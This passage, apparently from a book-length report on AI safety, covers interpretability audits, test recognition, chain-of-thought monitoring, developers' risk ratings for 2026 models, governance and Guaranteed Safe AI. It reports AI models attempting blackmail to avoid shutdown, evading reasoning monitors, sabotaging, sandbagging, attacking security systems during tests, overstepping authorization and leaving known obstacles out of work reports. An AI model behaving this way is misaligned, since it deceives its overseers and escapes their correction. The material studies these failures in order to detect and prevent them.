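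They also applied the lens to the model from the 2025 audit. Even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answer. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. An older method, the logit lens, showed neither word in the audited model.

This confirms that the goal left a readable trace, but the trace was easier to find than in the original game because the researchers already knew the goal and could look for the words "reward" and "bias". Most of the other words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". Even an auditor who noticed "reward" and "bias" would still have to work out how they related to chocolate.

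The lens also helps with the problem of models that recognise tests. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that this was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

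So the original perfect score was partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. But it still declined 167 times, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognition was not the whole explanation. Suppressing words such as "experiment" and "simulation" may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, so the exact figure of 13 is less certain.

The patterns the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and each is tied to a single token. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Well-practised skills can work without these patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misconduct might too. For instance, a model that had learned to flatter people automatically might do so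 without any sign of it in the lens.

### Monitoring written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is much easier to read than its internal activity, and developers use other AI systems to search this reasoning for signs of misconduct. It can reveal a lot. For example, one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", then considered whether it was in a test.

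But a model can leave things out of its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial". Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a measure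 of the models' control over their reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning to detect misconduct, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

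*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that within a year this monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related concern. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which can pass its activity through the same layers several times before writing a token, so more of the computation can happen without producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

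OpenAI concluded that the results make it more important to develop audits that don't depend on the chain of thought. Tools such as the J-lens are candidates, though their success with Claude doesn't guarantee they will work on a network with a different design.

### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit means little unless people know how often the method would have found a problem. Suppose that, before an audit, there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit never reports a hidden goal where there is none. If the audit detects three hidden goals in four, as the 2025 teams did, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.7%. If it detects 22.2%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

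Researchers test auditing methods on planted goals, which may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a little extra training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. Researchers might also not know where to start looking, since *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning process doesn't make it understandable. The auditor in an auditing game also usually knows that there is something to find.

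Auditors also need a new dictionary of features or a new J-lens for each model, although the lens is much easier to rebuild. The bigger problem is that detection rates varied widely in *AuditBench*, even among models built from the same original network. When developers change how they train the next model, they need new evidence that their audits still work on it.

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that human minds are opaque too, and people trust one another anyway. Human introspection is limited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that people can observe mainly their slow, step-by-step thinking, and often invent explanations for the rest. A language model's explanation of how it added two numbers likewise has little to do with how it got the result.

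This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete transparency before trusting a machine. It does less to justify trust in a particular model, because nobody knows a model the way Carlsmith knows his best friend. But researchers can do things to a network that they can't do to a person, such as swapping one thought for another and watching the result, which Dehaene and Naccache call "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists".

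Researchers can often test a particular suspicion about a model even when most of its network remains unexplained. The blackmail experiment, for example, counts against the idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only because it recognised a test. A similar experiment could examine whether a chatbot is human-compatible. Researchers would look for a pattern that represents what the user wants, replace it with the pattern for a different wish, and see whether the model changes its plan.

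## Two developers' verdicts in 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Experiments on a model's internal activity take time, and developers usually have to decide whether to release the model before they are finished. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after rating the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low". A few days later, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its tasks.

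### What "low" describes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm. It does not classify the model as beneficial, which is a separate question.

The rating applies to the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards it adds in its products. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped most often with harmless security work and with work that could serve either attackers or defenders. The same tendency to help probably explains both results, and Anthropic relies partly on separate filters to stop malicious requests.

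Filters can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, describes how Anthropic discovered a gap that had been in one of its filters for eleven months. The company then raised its estimate of the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. The earlier estimate had assumed better protection than the models had; the models themselves had not become more dangerous.

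### An argument in eight claims

The card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the reasoning behind "low". The report's argument about misalignment has roughly the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both the development and release of AI systems, and counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

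Suppose a company claims that its delivery robot is safe on hospital wards. Its evidence is 1,000 hours of trials without a collision, and its argument is that the trial ward was like the wards where the robot will work. A critic can accept the trial results and still defeat the case, for example by showing that no patient on the trial ward used a walking frame.

Anthropic's case has eight claims. Some concern "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's conduct in general, and others "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

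1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without people noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
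6. Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The third claim is important because a model with bad aims that nobody has noticed is the hardest case for behavioural tests. Anthropic gives four grounds for the claim. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current models' alignment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong and the particular methods used to train the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely", which is a stronger judgement than any of the four grounds supports alone.

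Several moderate grounds can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose that experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the other three grounds is three times as likely to look reassuring when a model is sound as when it is misaligned. If the three are independent, they lower the odds to 1 to 108, or about 0.9%. But if all three would be wrong for the same reason, they count as only one, and the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

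If safeguards would stop 60% of the resulting catastrophes, the remaining risk is about 0.4% in the first case and 3% in the second. A regulator would presumably treat those figures very differently. The real grounds overlap somewhat, since an audit of the current models and a good record with earlier ones are both reassuring only if people would have noticed a misaligned model.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and may recognise tests more often. Their capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get bigger. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The possibility of sudden change is a particular problem for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic released the model more than five weeks after publishing the report and gave it the same rating.

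The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument that its developers missed, so its criticism would be worth reading whatever its motives. Its approval is worth much less, because a misaligned Claude would also have reason to approve.

### The evidence about Opus 5.5 itself

The most direct evidence comes from an automated audit in which Anthropic observes a model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model had the best scores so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep boundaries people had set. Respecting boundaries is part of what Russell means by deferring to people, so this result bears on whether the model is human-compatible as well as whether it is safe.

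Anthropic had also made the audit harder by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good test because a model can appear to complete them only by cheating or exceeding its authority. Anthropic says the testing still has limits.

Other results were mixed. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on requests about biological weapons but worse on requests about tracking people and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). In single exchanges, it gave harmless answers slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic considers its results on child safety and mental health comparable to those of Opus 5. These results matter to the people being tracked or misled, and so to whether the model is beneficial, though they have little to do with catastrophe.

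Anthropic names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a task on judging conceptual arguments.

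METR's findings support only the card's conclusion about AI research. METR explicitly did not assess whether the model was aligned, so the card's reference to "external testing" does not mean that METR confirmed the misalignment rating. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. These terms are reasonable for work on a company's confidential model, but they give METR less freedom than an auditor with the right to publish whatever it finds.

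### From "very low" to "low"

Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in the audit of behaviour, but its rating is worse.

| Date in 2026 | Model or document | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 14 | *Risk Report* | Low |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

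Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 bases its verdict on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose a very low risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic found no new worrying traits in it. Such comparisons save a lot of work and are often sensible for small updates, but if the judgement about the first model is wrong, the judgement about the second will be wrong too. A less capable model can also have worse aims than its predecessor.

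Six days later, on July 30, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. This made the judgement about Fable 5 look doubtful, because one of the models was Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the rating changed from "very low" to "low" because there was more uncertainty after these disclosures. The rating therefore partly measures how much Anthropic trusts its own methods, which explains how a model with better test results could get a worse rating.

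Anthropic was right to revise the rating, and a company that never revised its ratings after bad news would be hard to believe. But the revision also shows how confident its assessors had been in a verdict they gave up three weeks later. People outside the company can't easily tell whether the new rating of "low" has a firmer basis.

### What OpenAI paused after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, also during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems better, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first time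 that a leading developer publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

OpenAI also began requiring an alignment test before its own staff could use a new model. In September, it again paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

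OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but the harm in these cases came from tests, and testers often switch such safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A rating that assumes safeguards is therefore a poor measure of the risk during testing.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. For one piece of evidence, a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the company ran the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation in a simulation where the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without product safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and the model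 could either look for a safer alternative or try to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round it.

OpenAI's announcement two days later, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what seems to be the same test. The company may have repeated the test or counted the attempts differently, but the difference between the two models is large with either figure. Still, Astra's score of 0% mostly shows that OpenAI had fixed a fault it knew about, because the company had modelled the test on the incident and strengthened its training afterward.

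The next version had trouble with the same kind of conduct. In late September, Sunil (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* that OpenAI had cancelled the release after internal tests. In a statement that Bloomberg quotes, OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

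OpenAI's explanation omits how often the model went too far, what it did on those occasions and what standard it had to meet. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse than GPT-6, which would mean that good conduct had failed to carry over from one version of Astra to the next. Or OpenAI may have raised its standard between the two, so that the same conduct would have passed in August and failed in September. People outside the company would need both models' test results to tell which happened.

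The decision is still a good sign. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, but this time it stopped a planned release because of bad results on conduct.

Withholding a model is also easier to justify than releasing one. A model that recognises tests may pass them without having good aims, but it would rarely have a reason to overstep its authority in front of its testers, so they learn something definite if it does so repeatedly. OpenAI could therefore withhold GPT-6.1 based on a few kinds of test, whereas Anthropic needed eight claims and most of a chapter to defend its verdict of "low".

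### The version that OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section on "blocker deception".

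Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new system, and 200 of them will not transfer. A good report would mention the 200. If the agent writes only that it has finished, the user may delete the old system.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of two faults, one of which was in how the model reported on its work. GPT-6.2 may be much better at such reporting than GPT-6.1 was and still be worse than GPT-6, so releasing GPT-6.2 isn't necessarily inconsistent with withholding GPT-6.1. But nobody outside OpenAI can check this without figures for GPT-6.1.

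The card also reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. This is plausible if GPT-6.2 does recognise more tests.

Mowshowitz's interpretation of the biology tests is less certain. OpenAI's tests showed very little progress since GPT-6, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected OpenAI's tests and did worse on them than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging. But the two groups used different tests, which often give different results even when a model isn't sandbagging. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines.

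GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the category for models that can help with AI research. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that such a model could alter evaluation results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Either might look like ordinary work. A habit of leaving obstacles out of reports is therefore more serious in a model that researchers use to study its successor. Even if the omissions are not malicious, researchers might judge the successor on incomplete evidence.

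The two companies' verdicts are hard to compare because Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, while OpenAI mainly rates capabilities and then asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A buyer couldn't tell from either scale which company's model is more likely to respect a limit on what it may do.

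### Who should decide

Both companies made these decisions about their own products. They know more about the models than anyone else and can stop a release within a day, but they also have a lot of money at stake. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 while it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. A serious accident could also be very expensive, so these incentives don't all favour a quick release. But investors can see a delay immediately and may never hear about an accident it prevented.

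Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside the companies. They could watch training as it happens, read incident reports and see the tests that went badly, which METR could hardly do in ten days with a finished model. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, a familiar problem with bank supervisors and accountants.

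Better access would not settle who makes the final decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes a November dispute over the risk from automated AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had pointed out that its own measures did not show a lasting twofold speedup. Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for this risk.

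Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment, but he thinks METR's estimate left the company no basis for confidence about the threshold. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Anthropic could still decide how to interpret METR's estimate, even though METR could publish a number that was awkward for the company.

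European law leaves the first judgement to the developer too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need a certificate before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles these duties, along with those under a Californian law on catastrophic risks. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting round oversight.

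Several large developers signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a release would have no legal power to stop it.

Stuart Russell argued in October 2026 for a stricter rule, under which developers would need a state certificate before releasing a system, as aircraft makers do. Developers would have to show that a system was acceptably safe, and officials would not have to show that it was dangerous before acting. This would also remove the oddest feature of the present arrangement, in which a company sets the standard, runs the tests, decides whether its product has passed and chooses how much of this to publish.

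One objection is that certification would favour large companies. If an approval cost $20 million, OpenAI could easily pay it, but a start-up with $30 million could not afford it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring certificates only for the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train anyway. The problem would return if small companies wanted to adapt those models. Further training on even a narrow subject can change how a model behaves on other subjects, so each adapted version might need its own approval.

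Delay is a more serious objection, because developers replace their models so quickly. If approval took eight months, about as long as the biology trial with 153 novices took from its first session to its results, a company would often get approval for a model it no longer wanted to sell. Users would also have to wait for improvements, including better safeguards. But both companies have said it would make sense to pace development, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 in under two months. A delay of that length seems bearable for a model at the "Critical" level, if the examiners can learn something useful in that time.

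The hardest question for Russell's proposal is what they would learn. An aircraft's wing has to hold one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Engineers can calculate that load, and they can bend a real wing until it breaks. Nobody knows how to calculate the most tempting situation a language model will face, or how to tell whether it would behave well in one that was one and a half times as tempting. An official who had to certify Opus 5.5 today would probably read the same audit results and eight claims as everyone else, and then have to decide whether "low" was low enough to certify it.

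A release certificate would also have come too late for the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing. Aviation authorities require a permit before a prototype's first test flight. An equivalent permit for AI would concern the test facility more than the model. An inspector could check whether the test computers are connected to the internet and whether someone is watching the agents and can shut them down. Engineers already know how to check these things and can do so without knowing the model's goals.

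## Proof instead of judgement: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to check a model's actions without knowing its goals. The network can remain completely opaque, but its outputs take effect only after a separate program has proved them safe enough by a standard written by people.

### Proofs that a short program can check

A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. A short program can examine every step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was honest. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using this fact to control machines much cleverer than people. Software would carry a proof that it meets a formal specification, and chips would run only software with such a proof. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would likewise operate only with a proof of safety.

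Tegmark and Omohundro expected the finished software to be ordinary code, because they thought the workings of neural networks were too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI systems would then rewrite those methods as code and prove that the code met its specification. People have already done this kind of proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort. Automated proof was improving when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of theorems from a library of formal mathematics called Metamath, and in 2022 a group at Meta reached 82.6%. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so finding proofs is probably not the weakest part of the plan.

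Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, leave the network in place and surround it with three components. Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors of this position paper, which describes possible uses but reports no experiments. The components are:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what people don't know about it;
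- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a **verifier**, which works out how reliably the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Let π be the system's way of choosing actions and m the world model. The specification assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens. The verifier calculates this number or proves a bound on it, and the system may run only if the result is in a permitted range, for instance above 0.999999.

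Dalrymple and colleagues compare present AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade.

### A drone that must stay in its zone

Engineers already write safety specifications for some drones and robots that must stay within a safe region. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the three components work together.

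The specification is that a drone must not cross the boundary of its permitted zone. In the world model, the drone can hold its speed exactly, and full braking slows it by at least 4 metres per second every second. It therefore needs at most v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. A neural network steers the drone. Whenever the network's output would keep the drone flying at the same speed for another second, the verifier checks whether the drone could still stop in time afterwards.

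| Distance to boundary | Speed | Distance left after one second | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 12 m/s | 28 m | 18 m | Fly on |
| 40 m | 16 m/s | 24 m | 32 m | Brake now |
| 28 m | 12 m/s | 16 m | 18 m | Brake now |

When the verifier rejects a proposal, a simple backup controller brakes the drone. In the second row, the drone has 40 metres left and needs 32 to stop, so it halts 8 metres short of the boundary.

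The proof assumes that the drone starts with enough room to stop. The verifier approves a proposal only if the drone will still have enough room a second later, and otherwise the drone stops while it can. So it never crosses the boundary.

This proof doesn't depend on anything inside the network. The drone would stay in its zone even if the network had a trillion weights and a secret goal. Engineers could also replace the network with a more capable one and keep the same proof, whereas test results, user ratings and audits carry over to a new system much less well. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect this to save money, because developers could check each new system against an existing world model and specification.

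A more capable network might still follow the rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose the drone has to deliver a parcel to a house just outside the zone. The network could fly it fast towards the boundary, release the parcel and brake. The parcel would cross the boundary, but the drone would stay inside and meet its specification.

### When the model leaves something out

If ice on the rotors halves the braking, to 2 metres per second every second, the drone in the last row of the table needs 36 metres to stop but has only 28. It overshoots the edge of the zone by 8 metres even though the verifier worked correctly. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a drone without ice on its rotors.

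One of the position paper's co-authors wrote a defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller if they differ. In this case, the monitor would detect the weak braking almost at once, but the drone would already be too close to the boundary. Someone would have had to foresee that the drone needed to test its brakes beforehand, at a safe distance.

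Missing facts like this can matter far more than the strength of the proof. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of failure on a flight is at most one in a million if the model is right. Engineers estimate that there is one chance in a thousand that the model omits something decisive. The real chance of failure is then about

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001.

Lowering the proven risk from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total risk, so the engineers would do more good by testing the drone in winter. Even if only a tenth of the omissions led to a failure, the total risk would be about 0.000101, a hundred times the proven figure.

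Small risks also add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the chance of staying safe is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and one step per second, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The true chance may be much higher, since many errors are harmless, but guaranteeing 99% over the same period would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

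Nobody can prove a figure such as one in a thousand. Engineers have to estimate it from experience, which still takes judgement. For the drone, however, they have to judge the weather and the brakes instead of a network's aims, which they understand much less well than brakes.

Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection in a 2024 critique, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain faults, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a broken transistor in the computer that ran the software.

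Dickson also complained that advocates hoped to prove a failure rate of 0% in the physical world. Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that Dalrymple and colleagues' position paper calls for a quantifiable risk, which need not be zero. This defence is fair, but Dickson's criticism fits the earlier paper better, in which Tegmark and Omohundro presented their plan as apparently the only hope for a guaranteed way to control superintelligent machines.

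The defenders' best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. Someone who approves a chatbot after a thousand good test conversations assumes that later conversations will be similar enough to the tests. If a world model includes a written assumption about how well brakes work, a critic can ask whether it holds on ice before the system is used.

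### From brakes to people

A world model can be imprecise without being wrong. The drone's designers don't need to know exactly how well the brakes will work, only that they will slow the drone by at least a certain amount. Specialists call such a description a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would include a range of things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

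But the more possibilities designers include, the less the machine can do. If they allowed for wind of any strength, the verifier would never let the drone take off. People could do almost anything after reading almost any sentence from a chatbot, so the verifier would block every answer if the designers included every possible reaction, but leaving some out might mean missing one that mattered. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbade a machine to exploit it.

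Biology raises the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine using an AI system to check whether a DNA sequence's risk of harm stays below a set limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell was a considerable achievement.

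Building a machine that refuses to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens takes much less biology, because the machine mostly has to compare sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easier early projects, along with computers that provably block logins without the right credentials. The list would be useful, though it would not stop someone from making a new virus. Even some sceptics of the plan like these early projects. One critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope for sound and useful approximations "risible", while another thinks most of the plan is unworkable in the near future but would keep the work on software security.

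Agents might also learn their world models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a model that predicts its surroundings and build a simpler, symbolic version of that model for a verifier to use. It cites research in which the error from this simplification could be measured. A verifier could allow for a known error. However, an error measured in familiar surroundings may be much larger in unfamiliar ones, which an agent that keeps getting more capable will probably encounter more often.

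Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good world models must be possible if AI is dangerous enough to make them necessary, because an AI system could escape people's control only if it could predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't show that people could build the model the proposal needs. A system could predict well enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone having a model that covers every such plan. And if what the system has learned is stored in its weights, people can't simply copy it into a readable model.

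### Writing down "harm"

Even with a perfect world model, people would have to specify which outcomes are unacceptable. Symbolic AI has long had the same difficulty, because somebody has to write down everything that matters. A rule like "don't give harmful advice" is harder to specify than "stay inside the zone."

An appendix to the position paper offers a definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the utility one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. For example, a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient does no harm if every alternative would have been worse, even though the patient ends up worse off than a healthy person.

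The definition is sensible, but much depends on the default. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a student with an essay, and her result is worth 0.5 to her instead of the 0.7 she would have had with help. The refusal did no harm if the default is set at 0.4, which is what students used to manage on their own, but it did harm if the default is set at 0.6 because her classmates all use chatbots. A verifier can apply either number correctly, but it can't determine which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point, and would like society to settle such questions by collective deliberation. That would at least let people argue about the default before a release.

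Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but this carries the same kind of risk as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for what people wanted. The risk is somewhat smaller for a safety specification, because the machine only has to satisfy it and gains nothing by exceeding it. But a machine with another goal may search for plans that barely pass, as the drone did with the parcel.

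Another option is to write the specification in logic and use a neural network to identify harm. This would draw on what language models have learned about human concepts, but the proof would show only that the machine avoids whatever the network labels as harmful. People would have to judge the network by the same tests and audits as before, though its narrower task might make this easier.

A developer could also try to prove that a machine behaves well in an assistance game, such as the off-switch game. Russell's idea of a human-compatible machine would then become a specification. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, such a proof would need assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and people can't learn those assumptions from behaviour alone.

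Proponents reply to critics that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what a system should do, and that better AI will help people write one. For instance, a model could look for cases where two proposed definitions of harm give different answers, so that people could decide between them. This seems a very good use of language models because it would help people find out what they think, though it wouldn't make them agree.

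### Other uses for written rules

People could write down their reasons as cases come up instead of defining harm in advance. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that separates moral from practical decisions. A moral module uses explicit logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A second module, which may contain a language model, chooses the most effective action within those limits, and a guard blocks any action that breaks them. When the system gets a case wrong, an adviser such as an expert committee tells it what it should have done and why, and the system adds the reason to its rules.

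Their example is an AI therapy assistant whose patient mentions that she has been saving up pills. The assistant has a reason to respect her privacy and a stronger reason to find out whether she is in danger. The moral module therefore requires it to assess the risk of self-harm, and the guard stops it from changing the subject. A psychologist who disagrees with the ranking of these reasons can find it and change it, just as a loan officer can change a line of a scorecard.

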